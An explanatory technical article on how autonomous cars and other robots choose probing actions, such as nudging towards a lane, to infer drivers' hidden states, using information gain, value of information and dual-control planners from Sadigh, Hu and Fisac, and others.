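# Robots that act to draw out revealing human responses and infer intent

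## Why a robot would act to learn what a person intends

Robots that work near people have to predict what those people will do next, and the prediction often depends on something the robot cannot observe. The standard example is a self-driving car that needs to change lanes but cannot tell by looking whether the driver alongside will brake to make room. The car can keep its lane and watch, or it can edge towards the lane line and see how the driver reacts, much as a person might. Roboticists call this movement a probe, and the general practice active information gathering. In *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues built a planner that chooses such movements by estimating how much they will reveal. They expected the idea to apply to other machines, such as a robot arm that a person is steering, which could commit to one goal and learn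 from the person's reaction whether it was the right one.

Automated driving commonly goes wrong because the car misjudges another driver. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pride and Prejudice*, cite a figure that more than 31% of disengagements (moments when an automated car stops driving itself and a human takes over) involve failures to anticipate other road users or unwanted manoeuvres. In *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants for Autonomous Freeway Driving*, Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) simulated freeway lane changes with two planners. One had perfect knowledge of every driver's intentions and aggressiveness, and it performed significantly better than the other, which assumed all drivers were alike. No real car has perfect knowledge, so the difference is an upper limit on how much a car could gain by inferring these traits.

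### The parts of the problem

The hidden state, written θ, is whatever the robot cannot observe about a person: a goal, a driving style, attention, willingness to yield. It sits beside the physical state x, the positions and speeds that sensors do measure. The belief b(θ) is the set of probabilities that the robot assigns to the possible hidden states. When the robot takes an action u and the person does a, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

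b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(a | x, u, θ)

The robot multiplies the old probability of each hidden state by how likely the observed action would be if that state were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The rule needs a model of how each kind of person behaves, and the usual choice is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, which Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, take from cognitive science. Each kind of person has a reward function R that scores what they might do (for a driver: making progress, staying in lane, not hitting anything), and picks an action with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward:

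P(a | x, u, θ) = exp(β·R(x, u, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β·R(x, u, a′; θ))

The sum runs over every action a′ available to the person. A high β describes someone who nearly always takes the best action, and β = 0 describes someone who chooses at random. Li and colleagues set β to 1. To find R, researchers mostly use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from recorded behaviour a reward function that would explain it.

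Entropy measures how undecided the belief is:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) · log₂ b(θ)

Two equally likely hidden states give an entropy of one bit, and certainty gives zero.

Together these pieces make up a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP: a decision problem in which the robot cannot see part of the state and has to infer it. The best policy satisfies

V(x, b) = max over u of E[ r(x, u, a) + V(x′, b′) ]

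where r is the robot's own reward for the step, V is the most it can expect from there on, and the expectation E covers the possible hidden states and the person's possible responses. The important symbol for probing is the b′ on the right. The worth of a move now includes the worth of the belief it leaves behind, so a robot that could solve the equation exactly would probe whenever a probe paid for itself, with no separate instruction to gather information.

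Problems of realistic size are too hard to solve exactly. Sadigh and colleagues describe the common shortcut, passive inference, in which the robot estimates θ from whatever the person happens to do, plans as though it will learn nothing more, and repeats the process at the next step. This is fast, but it drops the term that would make the robot act in order to learn. Control engineers faced the same trade-off long before self-driving cars. In 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described a controller that uses the same actions to steer a system and to learn about it, an idea he called dual control.

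### What watching misses

Suppose the merging car starts with a 50% belief that the driver alongside is the yielding type, who will usually make room when another car needs it. (The numbers in this example are invented.) If the car stays in its own lane, a yielding driver slows down over the next few seconds with probability 0.12 and a non-yielding driver with probability 0.08. Both probabilities are low because neither driver has any reason to slow down. If the car nudges towards the driver's lane, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2.

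Take the nudge first. A driver who slows after it is the yielding type with probability

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The same calculation for the car that only watches gives 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6, and the driver provides even that much evidence only one time in ten.

| What the car does | Yielding driver slows | Non-yielding driver slows | Belief in "yielding" if the driver slows | Belief in "yielding" if the driver does not |
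|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Nudges towards the other lane | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

After the nudge, either reaction from the driver lowers the entropy of the car's belief from 1 bit to 0.72. If the car only watches, by far the most likely outcome is that the driver holds speed, which leaves the car's belief almost unchanged.

The noisily rational model explains the jump. With two possible actions and β = 1, the chance of slowing depends only on how much more reward the driver gets from slowing than from holding speed. On an undisturbed road, that difference is about −2.0 for the yielding type and −2.4 for the other, so both prefer to hold speed by similar margins. When a car edges into the way, the difference becomes about +1.4 for the yielding type and −1.4 for the other. The drivers' underlying preferences haven't changed, but the car has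 created a situation in which the two types prefer different actions.

Sadigh and colleagues saw this with attentive and distracted drivers. In simulation, a car that kept to its lane and watched sometimes mistook attentive drivers for distracted ones, and the reverse. They then had eight people aged 21 to 26 drive in a two-dimensional simulator, both with full attention and while playing a game on a phone. When the automated car kept out of the way, attentive and distracted driving were hard to tell apart. When it nudged in or braked in front of them, distracted drivers left a smaller gap, and when it crept into an intersection, attentive drivers tended to slow and let it go. So small a study in a simulator is thin evidence about motorways. The simulations in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) also support probing, since a car that probed did better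 overall than one that learned passively, but they assumed that a person's way of driving stays fixed.

A robot that only watches can fail to learn a person's goal as well as their driving style. In her doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) simulated an automated car travelling beside a driver who might want to move into its lane. While the car blocks the way, the driver may slow a little, speed up a little or drift towards the line, and none of these movements is conclusive. The car probed by slowing down and moving towards the far side of its own lane. Once there is a gap, a driver who wants to merge does best to start merging, so the car soon learned the driver's intent. The driver also finished the merge sooner, although the car's reward function included nothing for being helpful.

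### Learning, influencing and being legible

In the running example, the car nudges to learn what the driver intends. The nudge succeeds if the car is more certain of that intent afterwards, even if the driver refuses to give way.

An action taken to influence succeeds only if the person does what the planner was aiming at. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, started from a complaint about ordinary planners, which predict where other cars will go and then keep out of the way. The result is defensive driving that other people find hard to read. Their planner treats the other driver's path as something that the car's own path partly determines:

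a*(x, u) = the driver's best response to the car's path u

u* = the path u that gives the car the most reward, given that the driver responds with a*(x, u)

Game theorists would call this a leader–follower game. The car predicts how a driver would respond to a candidate path, using a reward function learned beforehand from demonstrations in a simulator. It then calculates how a small change to the path would shift that response and uses the result to improve the path. The car plans only a short stretch at a time, drives the first step and plans again, a method called model predictive control. The scheme assumes that the driver can foresee the car's path over that stretch. Under this scheme, the planner does not have to compute a full equilibrium, which Sadigh argues people in traffic do not do either.

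The planner produced its tactics without anyone scripting them. When rewarded for slowing the other driver down, the car merged in front of them. When rewarded for shifting them sideways, it sat across two lanes so that they took the third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly and the other driver went first. Ten licensed drivers then met these manoeuvres in a simulator. They slowed down, moved left or right as intended, and went first at the intersection significantly more often, with all p-values below 0.001. Their responses did not exactly match those of the simulated driver.

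This planner's weakness is that it used one driver model for everybody. Sadigh notes that some drivers are much more aggressive than the model and would not brake when the car merges in front of them. A car that tries to influence a driver without knowing the driver's type is relying on a guess, which is the practical reason to learn the type first.

With legible motion the person does the inferring. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that are easy to run together. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal work it out early. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) has a simple case, a robot arm reaching for one of two objects that stand side by side. A straight reach is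 efficient and predictable, and for most of its length it could be heading for either. A path that curves away from the wrong object at the outset is longer but gives the goal away almost at once. The usual measure is a weighted average, over the duration of the movement, of the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal g*:

Legibility = ∫ P(g* | motion up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

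The weight f(t) is larger for early moments. P is a belief like the car's belief about the driver, except that the person holds it and the hidden state is the robot's goal. Dragan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that legibility and predictability can conflict. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that exaggerating a movement to make its goal obvious can make it less like what people expect.

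A single movement can do all of this because the person sees it and reacts in a way that depends on the hidden state. The merging car's nudge shows the driver that the car means to come over, and it raises a yielding driver's chance of slowing from 0.12 to 0.8. The same nudge raises a non-yielding driver's chance only from 0.08 to 0.2, so the car can infer from the reaction which type of driver it has met. If the car cut in so sharply that both types braked with probability 0.95, it would get its gap, but after seeing the driver brake it would still put the chance that the driver is the yielding type at 50%.

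Papers describe the same manoeuvre as serving different purposes. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* gives nudging into a lane as an example of making the cars there slow down, whereas the information-gathering paper presents it as a way to test the driver. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) combined both purposes in one framework in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, in which a car at an intersection may inch forward to see whether it can go, or reverse to make the other car go first.

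In Li and colleagues' model of lane changes, every action conveys information whether or not the driver intends it, and a single trajectory both expresses the merging driver's intent and probes the other driver's preferences. They calibrated the model on NGSIM, a set of vehicle paths recorded in real traffic, and it cut the prediction error for mandatory lane changes by up to 20% compared with a version without communication. The terms for inquiring and listening contributed more than the terms for self-expression, and the preference for inquiry varied more from driver to driver. This is some evidence that human drivers already behave as if they were probing one another, though a better fit to recorded paths cannot show that they do so intentionally.

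## Choosing a probe by how much it will reveal

To choose between probes, a planner needs a number for how much each one would reveal, and it needs that number before the car moves. In their 2016 paper on information gathering, Sadigh and colleagues used information gain: the entropy of the belief now, minus the entropy that the robot expects the belief to have once it has seen the person react. For a candidate action u,

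IG(u) = H(b) − Σ P(a | x, u) · H(b′)

The sum runs over the person's possible reactions a. For each reaction, b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule would produce after it, and P(a | x, u) is its probability, averaged over the hidden states with the current belief as weights.

The merging car starts with one bit of entropy. If it nudges, either reaction leaves 0.722 bits, a gain of 0.278 bits. If it keeps its lane, the driver slows one time in ten, which leaves 0.971 bits, and holds speed nine times in ten, which leaves 0.9996 bits. The average is 0.997 bits, so the gain is about 0.003 bits, less than one-eightieth of the gain from nudging.

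The same quantity has a second form that makes it easier to see what a good probe is:

IG(u) = entropy of the reaction − average entropy of the reaction once θ is known

Before the nudge, the driver's two possible reactions are equally likely given what the car knows, so the uncertainty is one bit. If the car knew the driver's type, 0.722 bits of uncertainty would remain, because each type does the unexpected thing one time in five. The difference is again 0.278 bits. A good probe therefore has an outcome that the robot cannot predict now but could predict if it knew the hidden state. The violent cut-in fails because it makes both types brake 95% of the time, so the reaction is predictable either way. A probe that drew random reactions from everybody would also fail, because knowing the type wouldn't help predict them.

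Information gain is an average over possible reactions, so a single reaction can leave the car less certain than before. Suppose the driver slows after the first nudge, raising the car's belief in "yielding" to 0.8. A second nudge would then gain 0.182 bits on average. But if the driver holds speed this time, the belief drops back to 0.5 and the entropy returns to 1 bit.

### Predicting the reaction

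In the merging example, we were given how often each type of driver slows. A real planner has to calculate these probabilities for every movement the car might make, so Sadigh and colleagues needed a reward function for each hidden state. They wrote the driver's reward as a weighted sum of features: staying on the road, keeping near the middle of the lane, reaching a good speed, avoiding extreme steering or acceleration, and keeping away from other cars. To find the weights, they recorded people driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed preset routes, then used inverse reinforcement learning.

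This gave them one generic driver. In principle, researchers could measure people's hidden state while they drove and learn a separate reward function from the demonstrations for each state. For their experiments, Sadigh and colleagues instead adjusted the generic driver's weights by hand, giving the "attentive" driver a high weight on collision avoidance and the "distracted" driver a lower one. The distracted driver in this model sees everything the attentive driver sees but cares less about avoiding a collision, whereas a real driver looking at a phone may care very much and just not have noticed the other car. The modelled driver and the phone user may well behave alike for a second or two, which is perhaps why the adjustment works as well as it does, but they would differ once the phone user looked up.

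The same method can be used to infer goals. In her thesis, Sadigh gave each possible goal, such as merging or leaving the motorway, its own feature, and each hidden state put weight on only one of these features. Because a belief over every possible setting of the weights would be intractable, she also proposed grouping drivers into a few clusters beforehand, so the car would only have to work out which cluster fits the driver beside it.

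Given a reward function for each hidden state, the planner can predict a reaction. Let u now stand for the car's whole sequence of steering and acceleration over the next N time steps, and a for the driver's sequence over the same period. The predicted reaction is the driver's best response:

a*(u; θ) = the a that maximises R(x, u, a; θ)

This is the leader–follower assumption of the companion planner for influencing drivers. The planner computes one best response for each hidden state. It then works out what the car would believe after seeing each of those responses, and scores the plan by

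J(u) = −Σ b(θ) · H(b′ after seeing a*(u; θ))

The sum runs over the hidden states. The robot's reward at each step is the fall in entropy during that step. When the planner adds up N steps, the intermediate entropies cancel, leaving the initial entropy H(b) minus the final entropy. H(b) drops out because it is the same for every plan, so maximising information gain means minimising the expected final entropy.

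The car uses two models of the same driver. Its planner assumes the driver responds perfectly, while its belief update treats the driver as noisily rational. Without the noise, a single observation would settle which hidden state is true whenever the two best responses differed. The update must also include the denominator of the noisily rational formula, which sums over everything the driver might have done, because that total is different for each hidden state. Sadigh and colleagues wrote their model only as a proportionality, without this denominator.

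If the planner assumes a single perfect response for each type, it doesn't have to average over every path the other car might take, and in the merging example the estimates barely change. After a nudge, the best response is to slow for the yielding type and to hold speed for the other, which gives 0.278 bits again. If the car keeps its lane, both types do best to hold speed, and the estimate is 0.0004 bits instead of 0.003. With either method, the nudge is far more informative. The shortcut is less accurate when one type is hard to predict. Suppose a nudge made yielding drivers slow with probability 0.95 and non-yielding drivers with probability 0.45. The shortcut would value the nudge at 0.34 bits instead of the true 0.24, because it ignores the many non-yielding drivers who would slow down and look like the other type.

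### Improving a plan through the driver's response

Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so the planner can't list all the possible probes and pick the best. It starts with a candidate plan and keeps changing it in the direction that improves the score, using L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates the curvature of a function from its successive gradients. The gradient is awkward to compute because the score depends on u in two ways. Write S(u, a) for the score if the driver does a in response to u. Then

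dJ/du = Σ b(θ) · [ ∂S/∂a · da*/du + ∂S/∂u ]

The first term in the bracket is the effect of a change in the car's plan on what the driver does. The second is its effect on what the driver's action implies, since the same slight braking implies something different after a nudge than on an empty road. Everything here is easy to calculate except da*/du, the rate at which the driver's best response changes with the car's plan. The best response is itself the solution to an optimisation problem, and solving that problem again for every small change in u would take far too long.

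Calculus provides a way round this. At the driver's best response, no small change of action can increase the driver's reward, so

∂R/∂a = 0 at a = a*(u; θ)

This holds for every u. The left side therefore stays at zero as u changes, and its derivative with respect to u must be zero too. Since u affects it both directly and through a*,

(∂²R/∂a²) · da*/du + ∂²R/∂a∂u = 0

and so

da*/du = −(∂²R/∂a²)⁻¹ · (∂²R/∂a∂u)

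The first factor reflects how much reward the driver loses by departing from the best response. The second measures how much a change in the car's plan alters the driver's incentive to act differently. Drivers respond strongly when the car's movement matters to them and they lose little reward by adjusting. The derivation needs a smooth reward function and a best response that isn't at a hard limit, such as a fully pressed brake. Sadigh and colleagues avoid hard limits by treating limits on steering and acceleration as features of the reward.

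The 2016 paper's formula for da*/du has its two matrix factors in the wrong order, so it does not follow from the line before it. A program with this mistake would still run without an error message, because both cars in the driving experiments have the same number of controls and the matrices fit together either way. The paper's formula for the noisily rational driver also has the symbol for the hidden state where the reward function belongs. Sadigh gives both formulas correctly in her thesis.

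A one-dimensional version of the merging example, again with invented numbers, shows how the gradient works. The car moves u metres towards the driver's lane, the driver slows by a metres per second, and the driver's reward is c·u·a − a²/2. The a²/2 term is a penalty that grows increasingly fast as the driver slows more, while the c·u·a term makes slowing more worthwhile as the car comes over. Let c be 2 for a yielding driver and 0.5 for the other type. The second derivatives are −1 and c, so da*/du = c. Each extra metre of nudge makes a yielding driver slow by another 2 m/s and the other type by another 0.5 m/s.

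Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, the actual slowing scatters around these values with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. After a half-metre nudge, the expected slowing is 1 m/s for one type and 0.25 m/s for the other. This difference is small relative to the scatter, so a driver who slows exactly as a yielding driver is expected to raises the belief from 0.5 to only 0.57. After a full metre, the expected values are 2 m/s and 0.5 m/s, and a driver who matches the yielding value raises the belief to 0.75. The planner's score for the nudge rises from 0.01 bits to 0.20. The score keeps rising with the size of the nudge, so the information term does not limit how far the car goes.

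Because the planner uses model predictive control, the car replans after every step with its updated belief. It can therefore stop a probe early if the first part of the reaction has already revealed enough.

### The weight between learning and driving

What holds the nudge back is the car's ordinary reward, which covers things such as making progress and avoiding collisions. Sadigh and colleagues added it to the information term at each step:

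r = H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ · r_goal

Here r_goal is the ordinary reward calculated with the current belief about the driver, and λ is a weight they chose by experiment. They described adding r_goal as, at the very least, a safety measure, since a car should keep avoiding collisions while it probes. Raising λ in this version makes the car more cautious. In her thesis, Sadigh attached λ to the information term instead, so raising it makes the car probe more. The figures below use the first version.

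Suppose the merging car earns 0.5 units less ordinary reward by nudging than by keeping its lane. Keeping the lane always scores about 0.003 or less, so the car nudges whenever the nudge scores more than that. The rows below are for a driver who slows each time.

| Belief in "yielding" before the nudge | Information gain of the nudge (bits) | Score with λ = 0.2 | Score with λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
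| 0.50 | 0.278 | 0.178 | 0.078 |
| 0.80 | 0.182 | 0.082 | −0.018 |
| 0.94 | 0.065 | −0.035 | −0.135 |

With the weight λ set to 0.4, the car nudges once, and with λ = 0.2 it nudges twice. Above about 0.55 it never nudges. How often the car tests other people on the road therefore depends on a value that the designers chose because it seemed to work. They mentioned techniques for adapting such a weight over time but did not use them.

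The difficulty with λ is that it sets an exchange rate between bits and driving, and there is no natural rate. Knowing whether a driver will yield matters a great deal to a car that needs to merge, and hardly at all to a car that is staying where it is, although the number of bits is the same. Value of information measures how much better the robot expects to do at its task because of what it learns, which makes it a different quantity. Sadigh and colleagues were open about this. They did not claim that their method solved the underlying POMDP better than earlier approximations, only that it produced better estimates of the hidden state. (The one attempt at a full solution that they knew of, by Stefanos Nikolaidis and others, dealt with discrete states and actions rather than continuous driving.)

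While running the experiments, Sadigh found that the ordinary reward also needed more than a trade-off between safety and reaching a goal. In some cases the car came dangerously close to the other vehicle or hit it. It also ran off the road, or swung from side to side in its lane because of minor asymmetries in the surroundings. These failures happened in a simulator, but they are a reason not to rely on one weighted sum to keep a probing car safe.

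Later work has changed the objective without settling on a standard one. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* also uses a heuristic measure of how good a probe is, and suggests replacing it with one learned for each kind of situation. Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, observe that existing methods derive a new information-gathering cost for each combination of dynamics model, belief update, observation model and planner. They propose a framework that separates the cost from those choices. They study a robot that must learn the dynamics of an unknown system, so applying the framework to a driver's state of mind would be a further step.

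### Three probes in simulation

Sadigh and colleagues tested the method in three traffic situations, each with one automated car and one other driver who was either attentive or distracted. They compared an active car, which used the objective above, with a passive car, which avoided collisions based on its current belief and learned only by passive inference.

In one highway test, the automated car was in the lane next to the driver's. The passive car stayed in its lane and the active car nudged towards the driver. The model predicts that an attentive driver will react clearly, slowing down if timid and speeding up if aggressive, while a distracted driver will keep the same speed and end up closer. In another highway test, the automated car was directly in front of the driver. The passive car drove on. The active car braked slightly, because an attentive driver was expected to slow down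 and a distracted driver to have more trouble keeping a safe distance. At an intersection, the passive car waited and gained little information, while the active car inched forward, which should make an attentive driver slow down but not a distracted one.

As with the planner for influencing drivers, nobody programmed these movements. The active car reached a more accurate belief for both kinds of driver in all three situations. The paths of attentive and distracted drivers were also further apart when the car probed, particularly when it braked and at the intersection.

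The simulated drivers, however, maximised exactly the reward functions that the planner used to predict them. The simulations therefore show that the optimisation finds revealing movements when the driver model is correct. The evidence about drivers the model describes only roughly comes from the study with people.

### Eight drivers in a simulator

Sadigh and colleagues recruited six men and two women, all with a driving licence and at least two years of experience. They drove through the same three situations using a steering wheel and pedals. Each person completed all four combinations of active or passive car and attentive or distracted driving, with the phone game as the distraction. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour one combination. They measured the probability that the car assigned to "attentive" over the course of the drive.

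Averaged across the active and passive cars, the probability given to "attentive" was 0.66 when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was distracted (F = 3080.3, p < 0.0001). The researchers treated this as a check that the two driving conditions differed. It does not measure how well probing worked, because it combines both cars. The evidence for probing is the interaction between the type of car and the driver's state (F = 1444.8). The active car gave "attentive" a higher probability than the passive car did when the driver was attentive, and a lower one when the driver was distracted. All four combinations of car and driver state differed significantly from one another after a correction for multiple comparisons.

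F-values in the thousands are surprisingly high for eight people. They almost certainly reflect many measurements within each drive, since the analysis included time as a covariate, and successive moments in one drive are far from independent. The statistics make it very likely that probing separated the two conditions for these drivers in this simulator. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would work with drivers in general, and no evidence about drivers over 26.

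The car nudged into the lane of both attentive and distracted drivers, but moved back into its own lane when the driver was distracted. It also braked less hard when testing a distracted driver from in front. At the intersection, it stopped inching forward if the other driver was distracted, and sometimes reversed to make room. Sadigh and colleagues attribute the difference to the trade-off with safety. In the objective, as the belief shifts towards "distracted", the predicted driver does less to avoid a collision, so the same nudge reduces ordinary reward more. The belief has also become more certain, so another nudge would reveal less. Both changes favour backing off. In a later overview for engineers, Sadigh describes the same pattern in a lane change, where the car gives up the merge if the other driver seems distracted.

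This does not remove the risk at the start. The car backs off because it has learned that the driver is distracted, and it learned that by moving towards someone who wasn't looking. How close it gets before then depends on λ and on the accuracy of the "distracted" model, which the researchers set by hand. The probe also had to be safe only in a simulator. Nobody asked the participants whether they minded being probed, and Sadigh and colleagues noted that people might not always react well to it.

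### What the 2018 article added

The 2018 article in which Sadigh and colleagues combined the two planners also adds experiments. According to the article, these analyse how the car's behaviour changes with the starting positions, test whether active estimation improves the car's actual reward, and extend the method from driving style to intentions. None is described as a new study of probing with human drivers, so the evidence from real people still comes from the eight participants in 2016.

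The analysis of the car's reward matters most, because the 2016 paper had shown better estimates of the driver but not better driving, and a car could in principle learn a lot about a driver without making more progress. The 2018 article reports that active information gathering improves efficiency and outperforms passive estimation. The work on starting positions is relevant to whether such behaviour could be written by hand. Sadigh argues in her thesis that this would be difficult, because the car's actions vary with the situation and the driver's style, which a fixed rule such as "inch forward at a junction" would miss.

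Some limits of the 2016 method remained. The optimisation was close to real time but needed to be faster. It also handled only one human driver at a time, and it isn't obvious how to model several who react to one another as well as to the car. The hidden state also stays fixed throughout the interaction. Bayes' rule in this form gives old evidence the same weight as new evidence, which is right only if the driver has not changed. After a driver slows for two nudges, the merging car's belief in "yielding" is 0.94, and it falls back to 0.5 only after the driver holds speed through two more. If the driver picked up a phone or lost patience after the second nudge, possibly because of the nudges, the car would keep relying on an outdated estimate.

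## Deciding whether the information is worth its cost

A nudge gains the merging car 0.278 bits regardless of how much the car could gain or lose by merging, so that figure alone is not enough to decide whether the nudge is worth making. Suppose the car saves 4 seconds by merging ahead if the driver yields, and loses the equivalent of 10 seconds in hard braking and danger if the driver does not. Waiting for the next gap scores 0. For simplicity, assume that a yielding driver always makes room once the car starts to merge and that the other type never does.

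With a belief of 0.5, merging scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 on average, so a car that cannot probe waits. If it nudges first, the driver slows half the time and the belief rises to 0.8. Merging then scores 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. The other half of the time the belief drops to 0.2 and the car waits after all. The nudge has raised the expected score from 0 to 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 seconds, and this increase is its value of information:

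VOI(u) = Σ P(a | x, u) · (best expected score under b′) − (best expected score under b)

The sum runs over the driver's possible reactions. If the car's model of the driver is right, the result is never negative, because the car can always ignore the reaction and do what it would have done anyway. Whatever the car loses by nudging is subtracted separately, so if the nudge delays it by half a second, the 0.6-second gain falls to 0.1 seconds.

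If the penalty is raised to 20, the belief still rises to 0.8 when the driver slows, but merging at 0.8 scores 3.2 − 4 = −0.8, so the car waits whatever the driver does. The nudge still yields 0.278 bits, but that information has no value because it doesn't change the car's action.

| Penalty if the driver does not yield | Best choice without a nudge | Choice if the driver slows | Choice if the driver holds speed | Information gain (bits) | Value of information (seconds) |
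|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Merge (1.5) | Merge | Merge or wait (tie) | 0.278 | 0 |
| 4 | Merge or wait (tie at 0) | Merge | Wait | 0.278 | 1.2 |
| 10 | Wait (0) | Merge | Wait | 0.278 | 0.6 |
| 20 | Wait (0) | Wait | Wait | 0.278 | 0 |

Information is useful only if at least one possible reaction would change what the car does next. If the penalty for a mistake is low, the car merges whatever the reaction, and if it is very high, one nudge can't make the car sure enough to merge. The nudge is most valuable at a penalty of 4, where merging and waiting are equally good options given what the car knows before the nudge.

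An explicit reward for information does not account for this. A car that adds information gain to its objective, with the weight λ = 0.2 from the earlier example, would nudge at all of these penalties.

### What perfect knowledge would be worth

If the car knew the driver's type for certain, it would merge ahead of yielding drivers and wait for the rest, scoring 0.5 × 4 = 2 seconds on average whether the penalty was 10 or 20. No probe can be worth more than that. Sunberg and colleagues estimated the same kind of upper limit for a simulated car crossing a four-lane freeway from the right-hand lane to the left-hand lane. They measured how long the crossing took and how often any vehicle had to brake hard. At an average of 0.5 hard brakes per crossing, the planner with perfect knowledge of the other drivers finished 9.0 seconds sooner than the planner that treated them all as typical, which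 cut the time in half. For crossings that took 10 seconds on average, perfect knowledge halved the number of hard brakes.

Without perfect knowledge of other drivers' traits, how much of the performance gap between assuming typical drivers and knowing those traits a car could close depended on the drivers it met. Sunberg and colleagues gave each simulated driver traits such as desired speed, following gap and politeness. They compared a planner that estimated the traits and trusted its single best guess with one that planned over its whole belief about them, including how that belief would change. When every trait followed from one underlying level of aggressiveness, both planners closed the performance gap completely. When the traits varied independently, the first did little better than the typical-driver baseline and the second closed about half the gap.

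Sunberg and colleagues attribute this mainly to what a car can observe. The simulated drivers spent most of their time near their desired speed, so that speed was easy to estimate, but the traits that decide how a driver reacts to a merging car rarely showed. If drivers who like to go fast are also the ones who refuse to yield, a car can learn what it needs by watching. Otherwise it has to create a situation that reveals the reaction, which is an argument for probing. They therefore thought that the mix of traits among real drivers needed more research. The study doesn't measure the value of probing separately, though, because the second planner could choose informative moves but also hedged across the drivers it might be facing, and its advantage combines the two.

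### Valuing a nudge by what can follow it

The value of 0 at a penalty of 20 was calculated for a car that can nudge only once. If the car can nudge again after the driver slows, and each type's second reaction has the same probabilities as its first, slowing twice raises the belief to 0.94, above the 0.83 that merging now requires. The driver slows twice 34% of the time, and merging is then worth about 2.6 seconds, so the pair of nudges is worth 0.88 seconds. Each nudge takes half a second and the car makes the second one half the time, so the nudges take 0.75 seconds on average, for a net gain of 0.13 seconds. A car that valued each nudge only by the decision immediately after it would miss this gain because it would never make the first nudge.

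To decide correctly whether information is worth its cost, a planner has to work backwards from the end of the plan. Hu and Fisac write the POMDP equation for V(x, b) as a recursion in costs, where the value at each step depends on the value at the next, and the value at the last step is a cost on where the car ends up.

Feldbaum's 1960 theory of dual control underlies this recursion. Control theorists later gave a formal definition of its learning half, the dual effect, which Hu and Fisac trace to work that includes a 1974 paper by Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse. A control action has a dual effect if it has a nonzero probability of changing the uncertainty about a hidden quantity, not just the average estimate of it. For a continuous quantity, this means changing the variance or a higher central moment. For a quantity with separate categories, such as "yielding" and "non-yielding", it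 means changing the entropy.

Some systems have no dual effect. In a linear system with known parameters and Gaussian noise, the controller's actions don't affect the variance of its estimate. If the costs are also quadratic, the controller can act optimally by treating its best estimate as the truth, a property known as certainty equivalence. Drivers are different because how much they reveal depends on what the car does.

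The recursion takes too much computation to solve except in very small problems. To find the best action at each step, the planner must average over everything the person might do, and each reaction leads to a new belief with its own best action to find. With only three moves for the car and two reactions for the driver, 15 steps produce about 470 billion different sequences. Real steering and acceleration are continuous, and dividing the beliefs into a finite grid makes the computation grow exponentially.

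Practical methods therefore use one of two approximations. Explicit dual control replaces the value of future beliefs with a reward for information, as Sadigh and colleagues did. Hu and Fisac describe this problem as usually easier to set up and solve, but the designer has to invent the reward and choose its weight. Implicit dual control keeps the recursion but simplifies it enough to compute, so the plan includes probing wherever it is useful under the simplified recursion.

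### Hu and Fisac's planner

Hu and Fisac built an implicit planner that actively reduces uncertainty without an explicit information-gathering objective, and they believed it was the first of its kind for robots moving around people. They model the driver's action as a weighted mixture of basic behaviours. In their highway example, the behaviours are those of a focused driver, who considers the safety of both cars, and a distracted driver, who does not. The weights are unknown to the planner and make distraction a matter of degree. A second hidden variable, the mode, represents whether the driver prefers the left or right lane. The planner also models how these hidden variables change over time, so it can follow a driver whose state shifts during the encounter.

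Each basic behaviour follows the noisily rational model, whose probabilities are awkward to carry forward in a belief. Hu and Fisac replace them with a Gaussian distribution centred on the driver's best action. Its spread depends on the curvature of the driver's reward there. Where the reward drops steeply, the driver rarely strays from the best action, so the Gaussian is narrow. This approximation is exact in the one-dimensional merging example.

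With Gaussian actions, the belief about the weights remains Gaussian after each observation, provided that the planner also fixes the noise level using an estimate of the weights from its previous run. Its covariance Σ follows

Σ_{t+1}⁻¹ = Σ_t⁻¹ + (B·U)ᵀ · Σ_d⁻¹ · (B·U)

Each column of U is one basic behaviour's best response to what the robot is doing, B converts a driver's controls into movement, and Σ_d is the covariance of the noise. The corresponding equation in the paper seems to lack the inverses on Σ, and as written it would make the robot less certain with every observation.

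The robot's action affects the update through U. Suppose the merging car is unsure of c, the strength of the driver's reaction, with a variance of 0.56. The update rule becomes 1/v′ = 1/v + u², where v and v′ are the variances before and after the driver reacts and u is the size of the nudge in metres. Keeping the lane leaves the variance at 0.56, a half-metre nudge lowers it to 0.49, and a full metre lowers it to 0.36. These figures do not depend on what the driver does, so the planner can calculate them in advance. But the belief about the mode is still a set of probabilities, and a surprising reaction can leave the robot less sure of the mode than before.

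The planner then builds a scenario tree. The root is the present situation, and each branch is one sampled combination of the driver's weights, mode and random noise, with its probability. Each node has its own predicted positions and belief, and the planner chooses a separate robot action there. Information has value because the robot can act differently depending on what the driver did, such as merging if the driver slowed and waiting if the driver held speed.

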